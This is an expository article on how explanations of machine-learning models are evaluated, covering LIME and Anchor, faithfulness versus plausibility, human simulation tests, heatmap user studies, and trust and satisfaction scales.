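# Measuring the Quality of AI Explanations: Simulation Tests, Trust Ratings and Proxy Tasks

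## What an explanation is meant to do, and the ways of testing it

Explainable AI is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain, in terms people can follow, why a model produced a particular output. The field grew alongside deep learning, whose models predict well but are far too large for anyone to trace their calculations. Researchers have proposed hundreds of ways to produce explanations, but they agree little on how to tell whether an explanation is good.

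Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), and the classifier rejects an applicant. The applicant sees a list of the factors that counted: a high debt ratio, two late payments and a short credit history. The applicant may want to know what to change before applying again. A loan officer may want to know whether to overrule the classifier, and a lawyer may want to know whether the bank discriminates. All three need the listed factors to be the ones that actually drove the classifier's output. The classifier here is the *task model*, the model that the explanation is about.

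Nobody can settle that by inspecting the network. The bank can print every parameter and intermediate number, but none of them is labelled "late payments". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) makes the common point that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers assess explanations through proxies, and different proxies rest on different assumptions.

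The difficulty remains even when a model is small enough to read. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, construct a toy problem with two features, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ has no statistical relation to the target y and x₁ = y − x₂. The best linear model adds the two features to recover y, so it gives both a weight of 1, even though x₂ serves only to cancel the noise in x₁. Whether the model "uses" x₂ depends on what "uses" means, and Haufe and colleagues complain that popular explanation methods never define the term. So researchers have to infer an explanation's quality from some test, and their choice of test reflects a view of what explanations are for.

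### Kinds of explanation

The list in the loan case is a *feature attribution*, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the output. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that each introduced an explanation method, and feature attribution was the most common type of explanation among them.

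A much-used example is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME needs no access to the inside of the task model and works on one input at a time. It first rewrites the input as a row of ones and zeros, for a text one position per word. It then makes many altered copies by switching some of the ones to zero, which deletes those words, and records the task model's output on each copy. Finally it fits a simple linear model to these outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily and keeping only a handful of features so that a person can read the result. In symbols, the explanation of an input x is the simple model g that minimises

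L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), with L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the task model, z is an altered copy, z′ is its row of ones and zeros, πₓ(z) measures how close the copy is to x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The user sees the weights of g. Ribeiro and colleagues aim only for *local* fidelity, meaning that g tracks f near x, and they concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if f is highly non-linear even in that region.

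"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME revealed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Other methods return rules. Anchor, a later method from Ribeiro's group, searches for conditions under which the task model gives the same output with high probability. For the loan, it might return "if the debt ratio is above 45% and there is at least one late payment, reject". Prototype methods explain by example. Hase and Bansal (2020) built a version for their simulation tests with students in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Their neural network learns a set of representative cases and gives each new input the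 class of the case it most resembles. The loan applicant would see an earlier applicant whom the bank also turned down.

Another kind of explanation is the free-text rationale, a sentence or paragraph in ordinary language. Sun groups the systems that write these rationales by whether they predict first and then explain the prediction, write the explanation first and predict from it, or generate both within one shared model. When a language model explains its own answer in words, the explanation is called a *self-explanation*. Free text can include things that are not in the input, and its form does not tie it to the computation that produced the answer.

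### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties of explanations that earlier papers often treated as one. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the task model's output, and *plausibility* is how correct and coherent it looks to people.

The loan case shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. If the classifier relied mostly on the applicant's postcode, the list of debt, late payments and short history is plausible but unfaithful. Any loan officer would accept it, but it hides what the lawyer was looking for. Now suppose that a form number left in the data correlates with rejection, and the explanation names it as the main factor. The officer would call this nonsense, yet it may be faithful, and the fault would then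 be in the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a real dataset with this problem, in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome the model had to predict.

When an explanation looks wrong, the officer can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the explanation. Nauta and colleagues collect several versions of this complaint, including one about saliency maps, which highlight the pixels of an image that supposedly mattered to the model. These maps can look very much like the output of an edge detector, an algorithm that only traces outlines. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird highlighted may well assume it is the reason the model chose the label "bird".

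Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and so human judgements of an explanation's quality measure its plausibility. They worry most about explanations that are highly plausible but unfaithful, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and wrongly takes the accompanying reasons to be the model's own. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people might, deliberately or not, end up with "misleading but plausible explanations". Because any explanation shorter than the model loses information and will be wrong for some inputs, Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure faithfulness as a matter of degree.

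### From simulatability to simulation tests

Lipton's essay also describes *simulatability*, in a narrower sense than the one later experimenters used. In the essay, a model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. This definition does not involve separate explanations. A scorecard that adds up points for debt and late payments qualifies, because a loan officer can do the sum on paper. No family of models qualifies automatically. A linear model with a great many features, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Trees add a complication, because the whole tree can be enormous while the path any one applicant takes through it is short.

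Later researchers use "simulatability" much more loosely, to mean how well an observer can predict the task model's outputs by any means. Someone who can carry out Lipton's calculation can predict the output, but an observer can also predict it without knowing anything about the calculation. For instance, if the model is usually right, the observer can simply give the correct answer.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed prediction as a test of explanations, within a three-level scheme. *Application-grounded* evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users doing their real work. For example, loan officers decide applications with and without the explanation, and the experimenter checks whether it improves their decisions. Explanations written by human colleagues are a useful baseline for this kind of test. *Human-grounded*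 evaluation also uses people, but simplifies the task so that lay participants can replace scarce experts. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people and computes a formal proxy for quality, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of features in a list. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this last approach is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model, though they also allow it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical.

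Their suggestions for the middle level shaped much of the later work. The simplest is a forced choice between two explanations. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, as originally described, the person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and says what change would produce a different output, such as how far the debt ratio would have to fall before the classifier approved the loan. Because open-ended answers are hard to collect in bulk, Hase and Bansal instead showed participants an altered input and asked them to predict the model's output on it. The term now usually has that sense. Whoever makes the prediction is called the *simulator*.

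Both simulations are *proxy tasks*, artificial exercises that replace the decision the explanation is supposed to support. Bank officers, for example, do not have to guess a classifier's output in their work. In an *actual decision task*, people make their own decision with the AI's help, and the experimenter scores whether it is right. Doshi-Velez and Kim's list of unsolved problems includes which features a simplified task must keep to preserve the essence of the real one. To find out, they suggested building a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells, so that researchers could learn which tasks have similar needs. They acknowledged that every cell would require an experiment in a real application.

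### The turn to user studies, and its size

Researchers turned toward experiments with people between 2018 and 2022 for several reasons. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) argued that most work in the field relied on researchers' own intuition of a good explanation, and that the experts who understand the models best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a review of 97 papers with user studies from a five-year period, notes that automatic scores are difficult to compare with one another and are not guaranteed to reflect what people prefer. The papers it reviews also often cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the debate over whether it creates a right to an explanation. For saliency maps alone, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) covers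 68 user studies in 52 publications between 2016 and 2024, most of them from after 2020.

Some researchers objected to testing explanations on people. Nauta and colleagues record the practical concerns that crowdworkers are paid too little and that results seldom replicate. They also record a deeper objection, that people favour simple explanations close to what they expected, so a method that accurately reports a network's odd behaviour scores worse.

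In any case, few papers on explainable AI report testing explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) estimated the share by searching Scopus, a database of academic literature, with terms refined over three months with a professional librarian. A search of titles and abstracts for phrases such as "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning" returned 18,254 papers. Of these, 253 also had a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "evaluation", "experiment" or "interview". Three people then assessed each of the 253 and found that 128 had tested the explanation method on humans, 109 had not, and 16 were off topic. The 128 papers make up 0.7% of the original 18,254.

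That figure is better treated as a minimum than as an estimate. Nobody scored the other 18,001 papers, and the second search left out "user study" and "participant", terms that Rong and colleagues used to find their papers. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. But Nauta and colleagues, who read their 312 papers one by one, found user studies in about one in five, nearly thirty times the share that Suh and colleagues report. In one in three they found only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look reasonable. Their sample comes from twelve leading conferences and stops at 2020, so the two counts cover different sets of papers, and the true share for the whole field probably lies between them. By either count, most papers that promise explanations for people do not test them with users.

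Thirteen of the 128 did not report how many people took part, and Suh and colleagues found that many of the evaluations were little more than a yes-or-no question about whether participants thought the output was explainable.

### What the measures assume

Researchers who test explanations with people can use a *subjective measure*, asking participants how much they like or trust an explanation or feel they understand it. They can also have participants predict the model's output, or score the decisions participants make with the explanation's help. Ratings and predictions are easier to collect than real decisions, but they are evidence about decisions only if the three measures correlate.

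Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) stated this assumption as a hypothesis in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. Under this hypothesis, good and satisfying explanations help users develop a good mental model, or working understanding, of the system, which in turn lets them trust it appropriately and perform well with it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review that presents the conceptual model of the explainable-AI programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, orders the last steps differently, with better mental models and better performance leading to appropriate trust.

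If every step in the chain holds, a loan officer who finds the listed factors satisfying has learned how the classifier works, can therefore predict what it will do with the next applicant, and so knows when to overrule it. Any of these steps can fail. The officer may like the list because it repeats what loan officers already believe. An officer who predicts every rejection may still be unable to say which rejections are mistakes. A nutrition experiment examined this gap between proxy task and decision in 2020.

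Users can make good decisions without a faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

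## Simulation tests with human subjects

People in a simulation test can predict a model's output correctly for reasons unrelated to the explanation, and Hase and Bansal designed their 2020 experiment to rule those reasons out.

They used two small neural networks as task models. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used tabular data, meaning rows of facts about a person, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates. They were required to have taken at least one course in computer science or statistics because several of the explanations involve probabilities.

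In each test, a participant worked with one of five explanation methods: LIME, Anchor, the prototype network, Decision Boundary or Composite. Decision Boundary edits an input step by step until the classifier's output flips, then displays the steps. Composite combines the other four methods.

### The forward and counterfactual procedures

The forward test has four phases:

1. Participants study 16 examples. For each one they see the input, its true label and the task model's output, but no explanation.
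2. They predict the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they have. They may not look back at the examples.
3. They return to the same 16 examples, this time with an explanation of each output.
4. They predict again on the inputs from phase 2, still without any explanation of those inputs.

Accuracy in phase 4 minus accuracy in phase 2 is the simulatability gain, which Hase and Bansal credit to the explanations.

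The counterfactual test has two rounds. If it were applied to the loan case, a participant in the first round would see an application, the correct decision, the classifier's decision, and a second version of the application with a few details changed. The participant would then predict the classifier's decision on the changed version. The second round would repeat the same items and add an explanation of the classifier's decision on the original application, but not on the changed version.

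A program made the changes by altering one to three variables at random in the tabular data and, in the reviews, usually replacing at most five words with words used in similar ways. No reviewer would write some of the resulting sentences, but Hase and Bansal kept them because the network still produces an output for them and they wanted to test all of its behaviour. Part of the counterfactual score is therefore based on sentences that the network would almost never receive in use.

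### What each control rules out

Keeping the explained examples separate from the test items stops participants from copying the model's answer out of the explanation. A LIME explanation, for example, includes an estimate of the probability the model assigns to its output, which reveals the answer to anyone who sees it next to the test input. Hase and Bansal count three earlier studies that explained and tested the same items. They tried to prevent this leakage by design, while some later researchers corrected for it after collecting the predictions.

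The first round, without explanations, measures how much people can predict unaided. Participants averaged 62.67% on the reviews and 70.74% on the tabular data, where chance would give 50%. An experimenter who skipped that round might credit the explanations with all of the accuracy above chance. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people to work out which attributes of synthetic images mattered to a classifier. The baseline group, who only compared images with the classifier's outputs, did better than people given concept-based explanations, which present the visual patterns a network has supposedly picked up. The baseline group also did about as well as people who saw altered images that changed the output.

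Balancing the data by model correctness matters most when the task model is fairly accurate. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 typical inputs, close to the 80.93% accuracy that the review network achieved. A participant who always gives the true label scores 80% without understanding the model. A participant who has learned enough about the model to foresee half of its 20 mistakes, and expects no mistakes elsewhere, scores 90%, only ten points more.

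If the model is right on 50 of the 100 inputs and wrong on the other 50, a participant who always gives the true label scores 50%, and one who also foresees half of the mistakes scores 75%. Hase and Bansal also used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so that answering "positive" every time scores 50% too. In the counterfactual test, each changed input had an even chance of keeping the original output, so always repeating that output was no better than chance. A screening test checked that participants understood all this.

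Because the test was balanced, mistakes make up half of it, but they made up less than a fifth of either network's outputs on ordinary data. The scores therefore don't estimate how often a person would correctly predict the network's output in daily use.

Participants also had to answer every item, because letting them skip items would make a very narrow rule look excellent. Suppose an Anchor rule applies to one input in twenty and is always right when it applies. People who answer only those inputs score 100%, while people who must also guess on the other nineteen score 52.5%. The lower score is a fairer measure of what the rule taught them.

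### Results of the 39 tests

Ten participants took a second test with a different method and dataset, which brought the total to 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy after participants received explanations, with the half-width of the 95% confidence interval.

| Method | Film reviews | Tabular data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
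| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only the two results in bold are significant at the usual 5% level. LIME raised accuracy on tabular data by 11.25 points (p = .014), and prototypes raised accuracy on counterfactual items by 9.53 points (p = .032).

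Both results are weaker than they look because the table contains twenty comparisons. If no explanation had any effect, two or more of twenty independent comparisons would still come out significant about a quarter of the time. That figure is only a rough guide here because the comparisons overlap, with every response counted once by kind of data and once by kind of test. The simplest correction for twenty comparisons would require a p-value below .0025, and neither result's p-value is close to that.

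The eighteen null results are no more reliable. The 39 tests were spread over ten combinations of method and dataset, so each combination had about four people. LIME's effect on the film reviews could be anything from a loss of 8.6 points to a gain of 10.6, so the experiment doesn't show that LIME is useless on text. Sixteen of the twenty estimates are positive, including all five in the counterfactual column, so the explanations may well have given a modest benefit that the experiment was too small to detect.

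Practice is another possible reason for the positive estimates. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that participants always did the round without explanations first and then saw the same items again, so they may have improved just from seeing the items twice. A large practice effect is unlikely in the forward test, because three of its five estimates are negative, unless tiredness cancelled it out. The objection is harder to dismiss for the counterfactual test. Colin and colleagues also object to showing true labels during training, since the labels may bias participants and aren't needed to predict the model's output.

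The prototype result needs a further qualification because the prototype network classifies inputs itself, so participants in that condition were predicting a different task model from the one that LIME explained. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them beside the input, which would account for the gap between the counterfactual and forward results. Memory probably contributed too, since some participants reported trouble remembering what they had learned when they had to use it.

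The experiment is evidence that none of these five methods gave people a large and dependable understanding of the networks they were shown. Those networks were small even for their time (the tabular one had two hidden layers of 50 units each), and the results don't carry over to today's language models. The results also don't support a ranking of the five methods.

### Ratings and correct predictions

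Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" LIME and Composite got the highest averages on both kinds of data. Prototypes got the lowest average on tabular data, 4.20, although they had the largest gain in the counterfactual test.

Hase and Bansal then ran a regression to see whether people who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the model's output on the changed input correctly. On the reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. On the tabular data, the interval was −2.6 to +5.3. They also adjusted for some people rating everything generously. After this adjustment, a rating one standard deviation above a person's own average was associated with a change of between −3.9 and +12.2 points on the reviews.

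All of these intervals include zero, so the regression provides no evidence that ratings track accuracy. As Hase and Bansal point out, this does not show that ratings fail to track it. If the true figure were near the top of the interval, at five points per step, accuracy would be about 20 points higher for an explanation rated 6 than for one rated 2, and ratings would be quite informative.

### An item that worked and one that didn't

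One counterfactual item began with the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model classified as positive. Participants had to predict the model's output for a changed version, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". Among those who had LIME or prototypes, three of six correctly predicted before the explanations that the output would stay positive, and five of six did so afterwards.

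LIME could have helped here. It gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a weight of −0.23, for a total of 1.04. The changed sentence keeps both positive words and replaces "sucks" with another mildly negative word, so the total should barely change. The changed sentence is still grudging, like the prototype, a review that called a film "a perfectly acceptable widget" though not a great movie. The prototype explanation marked "but" and "funny" as the important words.

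On another item, the explanations gave people almost no useful information. The original was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", again classified as positive. In the changed version the film was "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events", and the output flipped to negative. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after people saw the explanations, and no method improved on its first-round accuracy.

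Anchor's rule was that the output is positive when "bittersweet" is present, which did not cover sentences without that word. LIME gave five words weights smaller than 0.04 on top of a baseline of 0.91, so a participant who trusted it would expect the output to stay the same. Decision Boundary supplied another altered sentence that turned negative, but with different words changed, and participants could not tell whether the two sentences were alike in the ways that affected the network's output. The prototype was a review praising a first-time director, with no important words marked.

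Anchor's rule may have been accurate about the original sentence, but it gave a condition that was *sufficient* for a positive output, and the participants needed to know what was *necessary* for one. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the output it explains and still fail a counterfactual test.

### What slows people down

People may fail to predict a network's behavior because of the explanation's content or because the explanation is hard to use. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studied only difficulty of use. Participants had to apply a complete set of if-then rules. The researchers wrote the rules by hand but told participants that a machine-learning system had produced them. The rules didn't describe an actual network, so faithfulness was not an issue. This is simulatability in Lipton's original sense, where a person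 works through the whole calculation.

The rules described the food preferences or the medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on what they knew about people. For example, one rule might be that an alien who is "rainy and grumpy or calm" wants dairy or vegetables. In three separate tasks, participants used such rules to choose a suitable recommendation, check someone else's recommendation, and say whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was correct.

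Lage and colleagues varied the length of the rule sets (2 to 10 lines, with 2 to 5 terms in each conclusion), the number of intermediate concepts the rules introduced (1 to 5), and how often the relevant facts reappeared in different lines. An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that several rules share. The rules can name it and define it once, or spell it out wherever it occurs.

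New concepts added the most time to answers. Each one added about six seconds, and going from one to five added roughly 20 seconds. Lengthening the explanation added around 10 seconds, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two alien settings. Repetition added a few seconds at most, and the effect was not significant. This result gave little support to designers of rule-based models who had worked to keep rules from overlapping.

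Lage and colleagues found that people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the conditions were written out in full inside the rule than when they were replaced by a named concept defined separately. They had expected the names to save time, as abbreviations do. They suggest that separate definitions may make the rule set harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones.

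None of these features had a significant effect on accuracy, so the experiment shows what slows people down but gives no good evidence about what misleads them. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why any difficulty showed up in response times instead. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), the longer report on the same experiments, describes pilot studies that support this explanation. When participants had a time limit, accuracy fell sharply because they guessed as time ran out. The kind of question did affect accuracy. People made more mistakes when they had to say whether a changed fact would alter the answer than when they only had to apply the rules, even though they could see the entire model.

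The participants in these tests were unusually able. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept only the 367 who answered a full set of practice questions correctly. A loan officer who likes logic puzzles less might be slowed more or might answer incorrectly.

### Heatmaps that help on some images

Neither of these experiments used images, for which the usual explanation is a saliency map, or heatmap. Colin and colleagues tested six heatmap methods on three pairs of image classes. Of their 1,150 participants, 723 passed the attention and comprehension checks.

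Their procedure resembles the forward test, with changes meant to fix what they disliked in it. Each participant belonged to a single condition, so nobody did the same items with and without explanations. In each of three sessions, participants studied five training images with the network's outputs and then predicted its output on seven new images. Participants in the explanation conditions saw heatmaps during training but never during testing. They could all refer back to the five training images, so they had less to remember. As in the 2020 experiment, the network was wrong on half of the images.

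Colin and colleagues added a control group whose heatmaps were unrelated to the network and marked only what tends to catch the eye in a picture. If any colourful overlay made people pay more attention, this group would improve too.

They score a method by a ratio that they call utility:

Utility-K = (accuracy after K training images with explanations) / (accuracy after the same K images without them)

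They combine this ratio over the three sessions, and a value of 1 means that the explanations made no difference.

The first pair was huskies and wolves. Colin and colleagues had deliberately trained the network on biased pictures, so that it relied on the background of snow or grass rather than the animal. Participants without explanations averaged about 62% over the three sessions. Those with Grad-CAM, a method that produces smooth, coarse heatmaps, averaged about 82%, a utility of 1.34. The Occlusion and SmoothGrad methods also gave significant improvements.

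The second pair was two plant families that laypeople cannot tell apart by leaf shape. The best methods raised average accuracy from about 75% to about 85%. One of them was Saliency, the simplest of the six, which had been among the worst on huskies and wolves. Colin and colleagues suspect that its speckled maps suit fine features such as veins and leaf edges but break a large patch of snow into meaningless dots. Their experiment can't confirm this explanation, but it shows that the ranking of methods depended on which image features the network relied on.

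The last pair was kit foxes and red foxes, from the large image collection ImageNet. Participants without explanations averaged about 60%, and none of the six methods improved on that significantly. Participants who saw explanations from Grad-CAM, clearly the best method on huskies, averaged about 54%.

The unrelated heatmaps lowered scores on the huskies (utility 0.95) and the foxes (0.94), but not on the leaves (1.02). These results support the claim that heatmaps don't help merely by being there, which is weaker than Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

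They examined three possible causes of the fox result. One was faithfulness, which they measured by deleting the pixels a method ranks highest and recording how far the network's score drops. Faithfulness did not predict which methods helped people. On the huskies and leaves, some of the methods with the best faithfulness scores were among the least useful. The visual complexity of the maps did not explain the failure on foxes either.

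Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that a heatmap shows which part of an image the network uses, but not which features of that part. This is enough when the heatmap highlights the snow behind a wolf. But both kinds of fox have ears, so someone who sees an ear highlighted still doesn't know whether the network responds to its size, shape or colour. Using an automatic measure of visual similarity, they found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on three pairs of classes, and they arrived at it after seeing the results.

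Concept-based explanations are an obvious remedy, since they try to show the pattern itself. *CRAFT* (2022) introduced one such method, tested it on the same three kinds of problem, and reported that a version without heatmaps was among the best on the first two. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer method in a similar experiment with 465 people. The newer method improved on CRAFT for huskies and wolves and for otters and beavers, but on the foxes no method raised scores above those of the group without explanations. That group already scored between 84% and 89%, so the fox images were evidently easier to predict than those in the earlier experiment and left less room for explanations to help.

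Colin and colleagues used image networks from the mid-2010s, including one they had deliberately biased. Participants' success on the husky-versus-wolf task shows that people can spot a crude shortcut when an attribution map highlights it. This result is weaker evidence about networks whose errors have subtler causes.

### Setting the explanation's accuracy in advance

Colin and colleagues could only estimate how faithful their heatmaps were, because nobody knew what the networks used. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by not using a network. They generated wavy curves, each with a peak or a dip hidden at a random place, and told 200 participants that an AI sorted the curves into two classes. The peak or dip decided the class. A heatmap marked its location with an overlap of 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Even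 a perfect heatmap did not reveal the class, since it showed where the peak or dip was but not which of the two it was.

After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more. Average accuracy was 69.0% with fully correct heatmaps (100% overlap), 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. The drop from 100% to 70% overlap was statistically clear, but the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment didn't measure the gain over having no explanation.

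Individual results varied widely around these averages. Of the 51 people with perfect heatmaps, 23 got at least 80% right, while many of the others did little better than guessing. Even entirely faithful explanations of a rule as simple as "peak or dip" failed to teach a large part of the group how to predict. Of the 23 who predicted well, only 12 could describe the rule afterwards, while nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that a shape in a curve is hard to put into words, so some of the nine may have known more than they could express. But people may also have learned to use the heatmap successfully without learning what decided the class.

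These experiments are slow and costly to run with people, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes how researchers have turned to language models as simulators instead. A few researchers still test people, now with explanations written by language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) adapted the two-round counterfactual test to yes-or-no questions answered by GPT-4, a model from 2023. The 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first seeing only its original answer and then also seeing its explanation. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

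## Ratings of trust, satisfaction and understanding

In Hong and Roth's experiment, people became much more confident after reading GPT-4's explanations but hardly more accurate. Confidence is a subjective measure, like trust, satisfaction and felt understanding. People can answer questions about any of these in seconds, and no answer key is needed, so such questions take much less work than a simulation test.

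### How researchers collect ratings

The simplest method is a single Likert item, a statement that people rate on a numbered scale, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. A loan officer might rate "I understand why the classifier rejected this applicant" from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

A forced choice between two explanations avoids the problem that some people give everything high marks, but it produces only a ranking. Raters must pick one even if both are useless.

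Multi-item scales combine the answers to several statements. Hoffman and colleagues wrote one for explanations, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, with eight statements that users rate from 1 to 5. The first is "From the explanation, I understand how the [software, algorithm, tool] works." In the others, users rate whether the explanation:

- is satisfying
- has enough detail
- seems complete
- tells them how to use the tool
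- is useful to their goals
- shows how accurate the tool is
- lets them judge when to trust it and when not to

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system, so a completely satisfied user can still misunderstand it.

They also recommend an eight-item trust scale, adapted mostly from older questionnaires about trust in automation. One item is "I am confident in the [tool]. I feel that it works well." Another is "I am wary of the [tool]", where agreement indicates less trust. A third includes the words "I can count on it to be correct all the time." A loan officer who has learned which applicants the classifier gets wrong would have to disagree with it, so understanding the system better can lower the trust score.

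The two scales should be given at different points in a session. Users can rate their satisfaction after working with the system and receiving one or two explanations. They need considerable experience to answer the trust items, because they can't judge whether a tool is reliable after seeing it once. Hoffman and colleagues note that researchers had usually measured trust only once, after the last task. They recommend asking a few items after individual recommendations or explanations, and the full scale midway and at the end, because trust can drop sharply after an obvious error and recover slowly.

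### What a reliability figure establishes

Researchers who publish a scale usually report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer its items. When the items vary equally, it is

α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

where k is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of them. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, report an average correlation of 0.804 for a six-item scale, which gives an alpha of 0.961.

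A high alpha means that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the rest, but it doesn't show what the items have in common. Alpha will be high even if all eight satisfaction items mostly reflect whether a person likes the tool. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), participants rated explanations in 30 scenarios for satisfaction, trust, completeness, feasibility and several other qualities, and most of the ratings rose and fell together. Perhaps complete and feasible explanations deserve more trust, but people may also form one overall impression and answer every question from it. The ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

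Measuring a feeling with a single questionnaire item is worse than using several. Schuff and colleagues point out that without other items for comparison, a researcher can't estimate how closely the item tracks the feeling.

Researchers need other evidence to show that a scale measures the right thing. Hoffman and colleagues first had 35 practitioners at a DARPA meeting judge whether each of nine candidate statements was essential to measuring satisfaction. They dropped a statement about irrelevant details, which many practitioners found confusing, and reported an alpha of 0.86. Then they tested whether the scale could separate good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones find directions. Experts wrote the good versions, and the researchers wrote bad ones that were sparse and partly incorrect.

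The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00 (p < .08), and Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale is valid. A test with eight people is weak evidence for that conclusion. The 42.75 average is also above 40, the maximum total for eight five-point items, so the volunteers must have used a different version of the scale or a different scoring. The test only measured whether people notice an obviously poor explanation. It did not include a polished explanation that was false, which is the case that matters most for faithfulness.

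### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, an attitude toward a system, from reliance, what a person observably does with its advice. Trust and reliance don't always match. For example, a loan officer who distrusts a classifier may still follow it because there is no time to check, while one who generally trusts it may overrule it on an applicant they know well.

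More reliance isn't necessarily better. Raees and Papangelis use "appropriate reliance" for the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. If the classifier is right about 90 of 100 applicants, an officer who accepts every recommendation makes 90 correct decisions but catches none of the 10 mistakes. A trust rating is even less informative about this ability than the amount of reliance, because it measures a general impression of the system, while the officer has to judge one application at a time.

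Higher trust is therefore a good outcome only if the system deserves it, and *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) places this condition on any use of trust as a measure. If the classifier decides by postcode, a good explanation should make the lawyer trust it *less*. So a researcher who reports only that explanations raised trust has not shown whether they worked. A single score also combines different attitudes, since the same person, according to Hoffman and colleagues, usually has some justified and some unjustified trust in a system, as well as some justified and some unjustified mistrust, depending on the task.

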